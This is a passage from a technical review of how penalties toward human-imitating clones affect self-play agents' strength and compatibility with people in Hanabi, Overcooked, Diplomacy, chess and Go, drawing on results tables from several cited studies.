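The held-out moves avoid part of this problem because people made them, but matching human moves and cooperating with people are different abilities. In the wider challenge, the researchers trained another agent to maximise its score alongside a clone, without penalising it for playing differently. It matched only a quarter of the held-out two-player moves, fewer than the unregularised agent did, yet averaged 19.41 points with the human proxies. An agent with an accuracy of 0.327 therefore wouldn't necessarily be a bad partner.

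### How human are the human proxies?

Dizdarević and colleagues made four proxies with the same method, two for two-player games and two for three-player games. They trained clones on the full collection of games, 101,096 with two players and 46,525 with three, and searched over network sizes and training settings to find the best clones. They then trained the chosen clones with HDR-IPPO for 5 billion steps, a quarter as many as in the ablation runs.

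| | Two-player, first | Two-player, second | Three-player, first | Three-player, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Average self-play score | 22.55 | 22.97 | 20.88 | 21.21 |
| Zero-score games, clone | 11.42% | 17.70% | 75.82% | 66.02% |
| Zero-score games, proxy | 0.10% | 0.04% | 0.34% | 0.20% |
| Accuracy on human moves | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

The proxies are much more reliable than the clones, particularly with three players, where the clones failed in most of their games. The two-player proxies score about as well as the people in the records, while the three-player proxies score about two points below the human average of 22.94.

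It is harder to tell whether the proxies play like people. Regularised training lowered their accuracy by 3 to 8 percentage points, and the three-player proxies' first choice matched the recorded move less than half the time. The researchers point out that several moves may be reasonable in a position. The two-player proxies ranked the person's move among their four most likely actions, out of 20, about 95 per cent of the time.

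The researchers also compared two averages from the proxies' games with the human records. When a hint token was available in two-player games, people gave a hint on 47% of turns, and the proxies did so on 45% and 48%. The proxies were equally close to people in how much players knew about the colour and rank of the cards they played. These averages could expose a very unusual style, but an agent could hint as often as people do and mean something different by its hints.

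The researchers also checked one proxy game more directly, reviewing it move by move against the H-Group conventions. They judged that 88 per cent of the moves followed the conventions and described the mistakes as human-like, mostly applying the wrong convention. Some mistakes were less subtle, such as the three turns on which a player failed to play a blue 3 that a hint had marked as playable. One game is too small a sample to estimate how often the proxies follow the conventions.

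The proxies also cooperated well with the clones, but that test is circular in the same way as the ablation, because the penalty had kept the proxies close to those clones. No person played with a proxy. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) cites these proxies as part of a wider trend in which researchers replace human tests with clones. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) is one of the studies that keep the two kinds of evidence apart, testing its Overcooked agents with a clone and with human participants under separate protocols. In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues had already tested a regularised agent with people, without telling the players which of their partners were programs.

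The proxies are also difficult to use for judging regularisation because HDR-IPPO produced them, with weights between 0.10 and 0.30. Another agent trained in the same way from similar data is likely to resemble them, so a good score with a proxy could reflect the shared method as well as human conventions.

### Removing the penalty with three players

Dizdarević and colleagues separately repeated the training of two proxies, one for each number of players, changing only λ, which they set to zero. The three-player results seem to clearly support the hypothesis about missing penalties. The clone averaged 7.19 points with copies of itself and 18.92 with two human proxies, while the unregularised agent averaged 3.99 with copies of itself and 6.93 with the proxies.

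The clone's low average score of 7.19 is misleading on its own, because the clone scored zero in about two-thirds of its games, which implies an average of about 21 points in the rest. With two dependable partners, it avoided most of these failures. The same partners helped the unregularised agent much less, which the researchers attribute to incompatible conventions.

Lack of skill could explain much of it. An agent that averages 3.99 with partners that share all its conventions is playing very badly, so it is unlikely to do well with strangers. The result for one clone teamed with two unregularised agents is more informative, because that team scored below 3.99, less than either policy scored with copies of itself. Mismatched conventions would produce such a result, though the clone's fragility could also contribute.

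### Why was the unregularised agent weaker in self-play?

Copies of one policy share every convention, so drift from human conventions can't by itself lower a self-play score. The low score at λ = 0 needs another explanation, even if the agent did abandon human conventions.

Agents trained without human data show that the penalty isn't necessary for strong self-play. *JaxMARL* (2023), which introduced a software library for multi-agent training, reports average scores of 23.95 with two players and 23.83 with three for IPPO agents trained from scratch. Both scores are above the best average in the ablation. The training used the same learning rate, bonus for random exploration and number of parallel games as the ablation, and half as many steps, but the networks differed.

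*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) measures skill and compatibility on the same agents. Its two-player IPPO agents averaged 24.53 with themselves but 13.60 with its "AH2AC2 bot", a partner named after Dizdarević and colleagues' challenge. The bot averages 23.80 with itself. Two policies that are each excellent with themselves thus score about ten points lower together, as one would expect from drift. Unlike these policies, the λ = 0 agent in the ablation was comparatively weak even with itself.

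The hypothesis is consistent with this result if the agent replaced the human H-Group conventions with less efficient ones, which would lower its score even when it played with a copy of itself. But the agents trained from scratch also lacked a human reference, and they found efficient conventions. So if this agent did end up with inefficient conventions, something else about its training must have led it to them or kept it using them.

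It may have lost skills that the clone had. PPO uses a second network output, an estimate of how many points the team can still expect to score, to determine whether an action did better than expected. In HDR-IPPO this estimate starts untrained, so the first updates can discourage good moves. Dizdarević and colleagues saw divergence from the clone rise during these updates at every weight, and suggest the untrained estimate as a likely reason. At λ = 0, no regularisation then pulls the policy back toward the clone.

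*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) describes how a policy that starts out competent throughout a task can make errors early in further training, seldom reach the later parts of the task, and forget how to handle them. Methods that preserve the original knowledge improved results in every environment tested, and doubled the best previous score for neural networks in the dungeon game NetHack. In Hanabi, an agent that began to lose lives early would see few late-game positions and could forget how the clone played them. On this account, the penalty improves self-play by preserving skill, whether or not following human conventions is a goal.

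Poor exploration could then make recovery slow. Suppose both copies of the agent use an inefficient meaning for a hint. A better meaning helps only if the player giving the hint and the player reading it adopt it together. If one changes first, the team usually loses points, so training discourages the change and the agent can keep using a mediocre system.

The separate runs without a penalty fit both explanations. Their self-play scores fell rapidly, then climbed slowly, and had not settled by the end of training. The researchers add that this behaviour "is not observed with different hyperparameter settings", such as a different learning rate or network size. The unregularised agent in the ablation finished with a better self-play score than its clone. Its bonus for random exploration was 100 times as large as in the separate runs, which would help an agent escape a poor system. The ablation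 also used four times as many steps, a higher learning rate and a different network, so the improvement cannot be attributed to any single change.

Dizdarević and colleagues treat the small number of perfect games at λ = 0 as further evidence that the unregularised agent plays by a fundamentally different strategy. But a less skilled agent with the same conventions would also play fewer perfect games. The scores with the clone and the predictions of human moves are much stronger evidence for their view. The ablation does not include an agent trained from scratch with the same network and settings, so it cannot show whether starting from the clone caused the loss of skill.

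### One agent for each weight

The appendix describes one agent at each weight and mentions no repeated runs. The 25,000 games per seating give a precise average score for each agent, but they don't measure how much scores would vary between training runs at the same weight. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) averages its Hanabi scores over at least three random starting points for each method.

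The lack of repeated training runs matters least for accuracy on human moves, because Dizdarević and colleagues trained some of their other agents three times and found almost no variation in this measure. The eight agents' accuracy also fell in exactly the expected order across the weights. If λ had no effect, that would happen by chance about once in 40,000 times.

Self-play scores are less certain evidence of the curve's shape. In *JaxMARL*, the best run beat the average by 0.17 points with two players and 0.33 with three. Differences of that size could change how neighbouring weights rank, so the experiment can't establish that a weight of 0.13 is better than, say, 0.20. The evidence for a decline at the heaviest weights is stronger than a single agent would provide, because zero-score games increase from 3 to 21 to 113 over the last three weights.

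Scores with unfamiliar partners may vary much more from run to run than self-play scores. The IPPO result in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* comes from four saved policies. The standard error of their scores was 0.02 in self-play but 1.54 with the AH2AC2 bot, which implies a typical spread of about three points between policies with the bot. A second unregularised agent in the ablation might therefore have done noticeably better or worse with the clone. The agent at λ = 0.01 also failed with the clone, which makes a single unlucky run a less plausible explanation, but two agents are too few to estimate how large the loss usually is.

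## Why does training without a human reference leave human conventions behind?

The unpenalised agent in the Hanabi ablation lost the conventions it started with, because many systems of hints can lead to a high score and its reward did not favour the one that people use.

Game theorists call this a problem of equilibrium selection. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, treat a convention as one of several Nash equilibria in a game where players need to coordinate, so no player can gain by abandoning it alone. If self-play converges, it converges to an equilibrium. Its agents then do well with the partners they trained with, but a new partner may be following a different equilibrium.

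In their 2022 paper on Diplomacy, Bakhtin and colleagues argue that even unlimited computing power would not solve this problem, because there may be any number of conventions for cooperating and people may use only a few of them. Their clearest example is an agent that learns to communicate purely through self-play, which would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

### Two perfect teams that fail when mixed

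The problem arises even in a simplified version of Hanabi. Alice can see Bob's newest card, which is playable half the time. She hints "red" or "yellow", and Bob then plays the card or discards it. The team scores 1 if he plays a playable card or discards an unplayable one, and 0 otherwise. For simplicity, the hints are only signals, and Alice can give either one whatever the card's colour.

| Average score | Bob plays on red | Bob plays on yellow | Bob always plays |
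|---|---|---|---|
| Alice hints red for a playable card | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Alice hints yellow for a playable card | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

A team that always uses the red code scores 1 every time, as does a team that always uses the yellow code. If the teams swap partners, both new pairs score 0. Bob would score 0.5 if he ignored his new partner. Real agents have learned such signals. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) mentions Hanabi agents that hinted "red" or "yellow" to tell a partner that the newest card was playable.

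The choice between the codes can depend on almost nothing. Let p be the probability that Alice uses the red code and q the probability that Bob reads her hint by it. The average score is then

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Raising p changes the score at the rate 2q − 1, and raising q changes it at the rate 2p − 1. If the untrained networks happen to start with p = 0.52 and q = 0.51, both rates are positive, so learning raises both probabilities. This makes the rates larger, and the pair ends up with the red code. The same algorithm ends up with the yellow code if it starts from p = 0.48 and q = 0.49. If everyone in a community uses the red code, about half of training runs will produce a perfect partner for them, and the rest will produce one that scores zero.

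Separate training runs are less likely to settle on the same convention when there are more to choose from. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* describes a game in which two players score only if they pull the same lever. Nine levers are worth 1 point and a tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play maximises the score within a run, so each run settles on one of the nine. If each run picks among them at random, players from separate runs match one time in nine and score about 0.11 on average.

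### Why two-player zero-sum games are the exception

Self-play without human data has produced programs that beat the best human players at chess and Go. Those programs also learned unusual ways of playing, but these don't cause this kind of failure in a two-player zero-sum game.

Write u(x, y) for the first player's average winnings, which are the second player's losses. Suppose one training run ends in the equilibrium (x₁, y₁) and another in (x₂, y₂). In an equilibrium, the first player can't raise u by changing alone, and the second can't lower it. It follows that

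u(x₁, y₁) ≤ u(x₁, y₂) ≤ u(x₂, y₂) ≤ u(x₂, y₁) ≤ u(x₁, y₁)

The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all its terms must be equal. This means a player from one run does exactly as well against the opponent from the other run as against the opponent from its own run. The chain does not hold in the hint game, because both players are trained to raise the same score.

An equilibrium policy in such a game also has a minimax guarantee, which means that on average it earns at least a fixed amount, called the value of the game, whatever the opponent does, including making mistakes. In a balanced game, it therefore doesn't lose on average. Carroll and colleagues use two small decision trees to show how cooperation differs. In the competitive tree, the agent plans for the worst and expects 3 points, but gets 7 when the person makes a mistake. In the cooperative one, it counts on the person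 to help it reach 8 points, and a mistake leaves both of them with 1.

The guarantee holds for exact equilibria, and trained agents may be far from one. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA without any human data and tested it in a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. Five leading players, including the one ranked first on a popular website, played 26 games against it. DORA won all 13 of its games as Austria and averaged 73 per cent as France, the harder side. After a correction for luck, its overall average was 78 per cent. Yet a program trained specifically to beat DORA won about 90 per cent of the time. Since DORA was far from unbeatable, the guarantee can't fully account for its success against people.

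The exception doesn't extend to every zero-sum game. In seven-player Diplomacy, which is also zero-sum, two players can gain by working together against a third, and for that they need to understand each other. Yet self-play has succeeded in six-player poker, where the guarantee doesn't apply either. Bakhtin and colleagues describe that game as highly adversarial, so the need to cooperate may matter more than the number of players.

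### Joining a group that already has a convention

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested how much an agent needs to know about a group before joining it. They recorded a few of the group's actions and added a term to self-play that rewards the agent for predicting those actions.

The first environment was a simple traffic simulation in which ten agents moved around a grid, earning 1 point for reaching a goal and losing 5 for hitting each other. Over 20 training runs, two incompatible conventions emerged, driving on the left and driving on the right. An agent that joined nine drivers from a run with the other convention earned less. But adding 20 recorded actions, two for each driver, to a new agent's training was enough for it to adopt the local convention. An agent trained only to imitate those 20 actions drove badly. Choosing the right convention therefore took far less data than learning to drive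 by imitation, as one would expect if a slight lean early in training can decide which convention emerges.

In a second experiment, a speaker had to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach, using one of 20 symbols. There are 20 · 19 · 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol, and speakers and listeners trained separately communicated poorly. Cloning alone could produce a good speaker, which has to learn only three associations, but not a good listener, which also has to learn how to move. Combining self-play with a relatively small number of recorded actions worked for both.

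In the third experiment, one convention was worth more than the other. Two agents could collect plants worth 1 point each or hunt a stag worth 5 points to both of them, but only if they reached it together. An agent that hunted alone scored nothing for it, and every pair trained by ordinary self-play collected plants instead. New agents trained with a moderate amount of data from agents that hunted often learned to hunt, and they scored higher than the ordinary self-play pairs.

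The "existing groups" in these experiments were other trained programs, and the method assumes that the group has already reached an equilibrium. Human groups are less consistent, because people make mistakes and may follow different conventions from one another.

### Self-play agents and people in Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues dropped the assumption that people play an equilibrium. They built a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it. For each of five kitchens, they collected about 16 games played by pairs of people and divided them into two sets. They used one set to build a clone for use during training, and the other to build a human proxy for testing.

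The self-play agents did very well when paired with themselves but much worse with the proxy. They struggled to match even the clone, which only imitated people. The proxy's mistakes don't explain the whole drop, because an agent trained with this proxy as its partner scored much higher.

The most successful agent without access to the proxy had trained with the clone as its partner. Its training did not penalise it for acting differently from people, so the human data shaped its behaviour only through the partner. The hint game suggests why this can work. If Bob is a clone that reads the red code correctly 95 per cent of the time, q stays at 0.95 and 2q − 1 is always positive, so Alice learns the red code from any starting point.

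The researchers then recruited 60 people, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with a clone did better than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. The advantage was smaller than with the proxy. It was statistically significant (p = 0.01 against ordinary self-play) only after the researchers removed 41 games that were incomplete or in which the person wasn't really cooperating. With those games included, p was 0.06.

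The self-play agents' failures often looked like mismatched conventions. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, so they waited there for soup while their human partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they moved as if everyone would walk in a particular direction, and kept colliding with their partner until the partner gave way.

Training with a clone might help partly because the clone acts more randomly than a self-play partner, which exposes the agent to more varied situations. Carroll and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the main explanation, partly because agents trained with a small population of partners still did badly. But each population had only three agents, so this is a weak test of whether greater variety would help.

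### DORA among strangers

In the seven-player game, allies sometimes need to match their orders exactly. If one player orders an attack and an ally orders support for a different attack, the support is useless. Bakhtin and colleagues trained a second DORA for this version, again without human data, and ran games with one copy of an agent against six copies of another. The opponents included DipNet, which imitates people, and SearchBot, which adds planning to networks trained on human games. The table gives each lone agent's average share of the points. An agent as good as its opponents would get about 14.3 per cent.

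| One agent | Against six DipNets | Against six SearchBots | Against six DORAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – |
| Agent started from human data | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% |

DORA scored slightly below average among SearchBots and above average among DipNets, though SearchBot scored more than twice as much as DORA did against the DipNets. A lone SearchBot scored almost nothing against six DORAs, which is hard to explain if DORA was simply a mediocre player, as its own scores could suggest.

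Bakhtin and colleagues then repeated the training from a different random starting point. One DORA scored 7.5 per cent against six copies of the other, which scored 3.2 per cent when the roles were reversed. Incompatible equilibria can explain why each was so weak against the other, which a difference in skill can't easily do. No people took part in the seven-player tests, so the evidence that DORA would play badly with people comes from tests with programs that learned from human play.

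### People playing Hanabi with a learned agent

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña et al., 2021) compared two agents as partners for people playing Hanabi. SmartBot follows rules written by a programmer and uses common human conventions. The other agent was trained with Other-Play, a reinforcement learning method designed to avoid arbitrary conventions. Each of the 29 participants played three games with each agent without knowing which was which.

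Scores with SmartBot and the learned agent did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), but participants preferred SmartBot and said they trusted and understood it more. The 19 more experienced players rated the learned agent much lower than the 10 novices did. One participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." Experienced players have more conventions for a partner to violate, which may explain their harsher ratings.

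This study is only indirect evidence about ordinary self-play, because Other-Play was built to avoid the problem. The scores that Siu and colleagues gathered from earlier papers are more direct evidence, but the conditions varied and the tests with people were small.

| Two-player Hanabi agent | With itself | With separately trained agents | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD, trained by self-play | 24.0 | 3.0 | – |
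| SAD with an extra prediction task | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |

The extra task trains the agent to predict whether its own cards are playable. Agents trained separately with this task worked well together but averaged only 9.2 points when playing with people.

### Three causes of drift

The experiments point to several causes, and a penalty doesn't work equally well against all of them.

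One cause is that agents choose arbitrarily between conventions that earn the same reward, as in the hint game and the traffic simulation. If this is the cause, agents from independent runs should often fail to coordinate with each other as well as with people. Bard and colleagues found this in Hanabi, where combinations of agents from different runs scored only slightly above zero. Weak regularisation toward human behaviour can be enough in these cases, because the agent earns the same reward when it follows the human convention.

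Wolski and colleagues found that cross-play scores tend to cluster around several values, so a test with only a handful of runs may miss some of the clusters. They also checked whether the details of the code matter by pairing agents from 11 versions of one method in the cooperative game Yokai. Agents scored 4.89 on average with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from another, so repeated runs of one program were an adequate test, at least for that method and game.

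Drift can also happen because the reward omits something people care about. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from Overcooked. A person dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup, but the agent adds onions to the pot and ruins the order. The agent had encountered various conventions by training with a pool of self-play partners, but all of them were trying to maximise the score and none preferred tomatoes.

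People also have preferences about how a partner plays. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 241 people each played Hanabi with two of eight agents. The team's score was only weakly correlated with how people rated the teamwork (r = 0.35, or 0.20 when an agent that moved at random was excluded). People reacted badly when an agent discarded a card that it had enough information to tell was playable. Training an agent only on the final score does not penalise a move for looking foolish to a human partner.

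If the reward causes agents to depart from human behaviour, independent runs should depart in the same way, and adding the missing preference to the reward should correct them. A light penalty for departing from human behaviour may not, because acting as people want earns fewer points and the penalty has to outweigh the difference. Independent runs can also behave alike because the learning algorithm favours a certain solution, as when every ordinary self-play pair in the stag experiment collected plants. Changing the reward and the algorithm separately would distinguish these explanations.

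The remaining case is an agent that starts as a clone of human play and loses human habits when it trains freely. Equal rewards alone can't explain this loss. In the hint game, a pair that starts with p = q = 0.95 moves toward the red code even without a penalty, because each player already does best by matching the other. Something else has to push the agents away, such as a private convention that earns slightly more reward or damage from noisy early updates.

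An agent could also forget human habits through disuse, just as it forgets late-game skills when it seldom gets that far. If it plays only with copies of itself, it may stop meeting situations that people create. Neither the reward nor a penalty for departing from human play will then correct what it forgets about those situations, if the penalty applies only in situations the agent reaches. The penalty may still help by keeping the agent's games close to human ones.

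Bakhtin and colleagues measured such a decline in Diplomacy. In the training games of the agent started from human data in the table above, a fixed human model suggested moves, but the agent had no penalty for its choices among them. Its share against six SearchBots fell from 36.3 per cent after 50,000 training updates to 34.3 per cent after 100,000 and 28.4 per cent after 300,000. Against DipNets, its share fell from 45.6 to 35.9 per cent. Both declines are about two and a half times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. When the suggestions could also change during training, the agent got only 20.5 per cent against SearchBots after 100,000 updates.

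A general loss of skill would produce the same decline, so these scores don't prove that the agent lost human habits in particular. Knowing whether the agent was still improving among agents like itself would help tell the two explanations apart. Bakhtin and colleagues' 2022 paper describes an earlier case in which reinforcement learning made a Diplomacy agent stronger among self-play agents but weaker against agents that imitated people.

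The table sets out what one would expect if only one cause were at work.

| Cause | Independent runs from scratch, paired together | Training that starts from a clone | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary choice | Often fail | Stays compatible with people | A few observations or a light penalty |
| Missing reward | Work well | Moves away from people in a similar direction each time | A better reward or a heavier penalty |
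| Lost habits | Not informative, since the agents had no human habits | Starts compatible and gets worse, mainly in situations that self-play no longer reaches | Continued practice on human games, or a penalty that keeps play near them |

The Hanabi ablation had only one agent with no penalty, so it can't separate these causes. Training several unpenalised agents from the same clone would be more informative. If they worked well together but not with the clone, a shared advantage of the new conventions would be the more likely explanation. Researchers could also group the held-out human moves by whether the agents still reach the positions where they were made. Errors concentrated in positions the agents no longer reach would suggest lost habits.

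### Can a non-human strategy still work with people?

An agent can act unlike people and still be a good partner. Dizdarević and colleagues trained one such agent alongside a clone in Hanabi, and it was a good partner for the human proxies. In the 2025 study by Siu and colleagues, agents trained with off-belief learning, which uses no human data, received some of the highest teamwork ratings.

An agent may also cope with many conventions without adopting any one of them. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in the ring-shaped Overcooked kitchen. Only the agent trained on a diverse set of conventions beat the average score of 3.25 that people achieved with an expert human partner, though the evidence was modest (p = 0.045). In just under half of the 5,000 examined situations that this agent encountered while playing with people, one particular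 convention was more likely than all the others combined.

People can adapt to an agent's habits. Carroll and colleagues saw participants learn a self-play agent's fixed route through a cramped kitchen and step out of its way. They suggest this is one reason self-play agents did less badly with people than with the human proxy, which couldn't adapt. Tests with fixed proxies therefore underrate some agents, but a score achieved with people may hide a frustrating partnership if the person did all the adapting.

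Human conventions are also not always the best available. One SearchBot scored 1.1 per cent against six copies of DORA, which suggests that DORA's way of playing was at least strong enough to defeat a capable agent that played differently. But the best convention for a group of copies may be useless to an agent that has to work with people. The risk is greatest when a partner must interpret an action or match it exactly, as with a hint in Hanabi or a supported attack in Diplomacy. An unusual route across an empty kitchen may cause no trouble, because a partner doesn't have to interpret or match it.

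## Why can too strong a penalty stop a policy from generalising?

A heavy penalty keeps an agent close to the clone everywhere, including where the clone plays badly. Clones tend to play badly in situations that are rare in the human records. In some games, they also play ordinary positions worse than the people they copy. A heavily penalised agent can inherit either weakness.

### How small errors grow

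Behavioural cloning trains a network on positions that people reached, but once the clone starts playing, its own actions determine which positions come next. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes how errors can then compound. An action that differs from the expert's leads to a position the expert rarely visited. The clone has few examples there, so it is more likely to go wrong again, and each new error takes it further from its data. The positions it meets in play then differ from those it was trained on, a mismatch researchers call covariate shift.

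Suppose a clone makes an error on 1 per cent of turns in familiar positions. The two-player Hanabi games collected by Dizdarević and colleagues last 66 turns on average. In a game of that length, the clone would spoil less than one turn on average if errors had no after-effects, but 18 if it never recovered from its first error. In general, an error can spoil every later turn, so when errors are rare, the expected number of spoiled turns is roughly εH²/2, where ε is the error rate and H is the number of turns in the game. Doubling the length of the game therefore quadruples the damage. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) credits Ross and Bagnell with proving in 2010 that the loss of reward can be of order εH².

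The clone gets no information from training about what the expert would do in states that never occur in the data. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) says that the learner must then play an essentially arbitrary policy. A neural network will still output a prediction based on similarities it has learned, and the prediction may be good, but cloning provides no check on it.

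Quadratic growth is the worst case. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) points out that cloning often works well in practice, and plain cloning solves several widely used test tasks if the network is flexible enough. If the network can represent the expert's policy exactly and has unlimited data, ε falls to zero, so there are no errors to compound.

How fast errors grow also depends on how forgiving the task is. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) explains that in continuous control, where a policy sets quantities such as forces or steering angles, errors can grow exponentially if the system amplifies small disturbances. Hanabi is fairly unforgiving because a team can't recover a lost life or a discarded 5.

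### What the penalty does where the clone is wrong

In the earlier Hanabi example, with the policy first in the KL divergence, the better action needed an advantage of 2.9λ to overcome the clone's odds of 19 to 1. If the clone favours a mistake by 10,000 to 1 in a position unlike any in its data, the advantage must exceed 9.2λ. The same λ penalises the agent more heavily wherever the clone is more confident, even when the clone is wrong. A clone that spread its probability over many actions in unfamiliar positions would do less harm, because the agent could follow the reward there with little penalty.

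Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found that clones often do the opposite. They worked with simulated robots, whose policies give a mean action and a variance around it. The clones' variance was small near the demonstrations, as it should be, but it shrank almost to zero further away. The KL divergence contains the term

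(policy mean − reference mean)² / (2 · reference variance)

so a variance ten times smaller makes the same departure ten times as costly. The penalty can therefore be strongest in the states where the clone has the least evidence.

One of their experiments isolates this effect. A simulated hand had to unlatch and open a door after 25 demonstrations. The researchers trained agents with references that had the same mean actions but different variances. Those mean actions alone opened the door about 80 per cent of the time. When the variances came from standard neural-network methods, the trained agents succeeded at most 20 per cent of the time. When they came from a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from its data, the agent succeeded nearly every time. The neural-network variances already had a minimum value, so setting one is not enough to prevent the problem.

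The recommended actions were the same throughout the experiment, which is good evidence that misplaced confidence harmed the agent. But copying alone does not explain why the agent succeeded only 20 per cent of the time when the reference succeeded 80 per cent of the time. Rudner and colleagues show that the training gradients grow without limit as the reference variance approaches zero, which makes learning unstable. An overconfident reference can therefore disrupt training as well as pass on its mistakes.

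This instability is less of a danger in the Hanabi ablation, where actions are discrete and the reference comes first in the divergence. If the clone always makes a certain mistake, the best policy makes it with a probability equal to the penalty's relative weight, λ/(1 − λ), divided by the reward the mistake loses, up to a maximum of 1. That relative weight is about 16 times as large at λ = 0.70 as at λ = 0.13, so the policy could make a mistake that loses a lot of reward about 16 times as often. This fits the collapses that appeared only under heavier penalties.

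### Why a clone can play worse than the people it copies

A clone predicts what a population of players would do, which may not match how any one of them plays. Suppose ten players each blunder in a different tenth of all positions. In every position, nine of them find the right move, so a clone that always takes its most likely action avoids these blunders and plays better than any of the ten. A clone that samples its actions from the predicted probabilities blunders as often as they do.

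The choice matters a great deal in Hanabi. Jacob and colleagues trained a clone on about 236,000 two-player games with an average score of 15.88. In self-play, the clone averaged 19.72 points when it took its most likely action and only 8.81 when it sampled. They found that the sampling clone made many mistakes, partly because it drew unlikely actions and partly because the human records contain bad moves.

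Averaging doesn't give a clone skills it lacks. Strong chess players calculate several moves ahead, while a clone picks its move without looking ahead at all. The best-known chess clones are the Maia models, each trained on about 10 million games by players in a narrow band of ratings. Jacob and colleagues report that the weakest Maia model seems to outplay the people it imitates if it favours its most likely moves. But from one rating band to the next, the models improve much less than the players do. The strongest model, trained on players rated 1900 to 1999, is clearly weaker than those players except in very fast games, where people have little time to calculate.

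### The closest imitation is not the most human-like play

If clones fall short because they don't plan, adding some planning should make them stronger and more like strong human players. Jacob and colleagues tested this in chess and Go with their tree search, which uses a clone as its fixed prior. A larger value of the constant c in the search rule, which they call c_puct, keeps the search closer to the clone.

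The search explored 50 continuations for each move. The chess columns in the table are for the strongest Maia model, and the Go columns are for a clone trained on about 73,000 professional games. Accuracy again refers to held-out human moves. The win rates come from 1,000 games against the clone alone, with a draw counted as half a win.

| c_puct | Chess accuracy | Chess win rate | Go accuracy | Go win rate |
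|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone alone | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

Weakening the penalty made the programs stronger at every step, but their accuracy rose only until c_puct = 2 in both games, then fell. Programs that stayed closer to the clone than that were therefore less like the people it imitates. The gains in accuracy are small, 1.1 percentage points in chess and 0.7 in Go, but the standard errors are only about 0.1.

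When both sides strongly favoured their most likely moves, the search with c_puct = 2 still won 86 per cent of the time in chess and 85 per cent in Go, so the gain in strength doesn't come only from the clone's occasional random blunders. The search improved the probabilities given to human moves as well as the first choice. At c_puct = 2, the prediction loss fell from 1.440 to 1.418 in chess and from 1.388 to 1.362 in Go.

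Stronger players and players with more time probably plan more, and the search improved accuracy more for both, which further supports the idea that it supplies missing planning. Its best setting added 0.2 percentage points for players rated around 1100, 0.5 for those around 1500 and 1.1 for those around 1900. Among the strongest group, the gain was 0.8 points in three-minute games and 2.2 points in the slowest games, although the second figure has a standard error of about 0.6.

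Earlier chess research had found that adding search to a clone made it much worse at predicting human moves. Jacob and colleagues note that the earlier work used a standard engine's settings, while they tried a different range. If the earlier settings gave the clone too little weight, that would explain why the results disagree.

The accuracy tests show that a strong penalty can preserve a clone's weaknesses even in positions that people commonly reach. They provide little evidence about the unfamiliar positions that an agent's own errors create, because the test positions came from human games. They also don't test play with a partner, since chess and Go don't involve one.

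### The same trade-off in Diplomacy and Hanabi

Jacob and colleagues tested their piKL-Hedge agent in Diplomacy against six copies of the clone trained to imitate human play. An equal share of the points would be about 14.3 per cent. The agent got 21.1 per cent with λ = 0.1, 44.2 per cent with λ = 0.01 and 52.7 per cent with λ = 0.001. Without a penalty, its score fell to 46.5 per cent. The heaviest penalty, λ = 0.1, preserved the clone's accuracy in predicting human moves but prevented most of the possible improvement in score.

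The researchers also seated agents at random from a mixed pool that included clones and planning agents. There, the agent with λ = 0.001 scored 32.9 per cent, while the one with λ = 0.1 scored only 15.6 per cent. Staying close to the clone didn't help the agent cope with this variety of players, presumably because stronger opponents exploited its weaker play. The result might differ in a cooperative game, where a partner has no reason to exploit mistakes.

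For Hanabi, Jacob and colleagues added a search that estimates the value of each legal action. It simulates the rest of the game many times, assuming that everyone follows the clone after that action, and averages the final scores. Both players in the table used this search and sampled their actions.

| λ | Accuracy on human moves | Average self-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Clone alone | 63.6% | 8.81 |
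| 10 | 63.7% | 15.23 |
| 5 | 63.5% | 18.65 |
| 2 | 62.4% | 21.63 |
| 1 | 60.2% | 22.60 |
| 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.11 |
| 0 | 25.3% | 20.23 |

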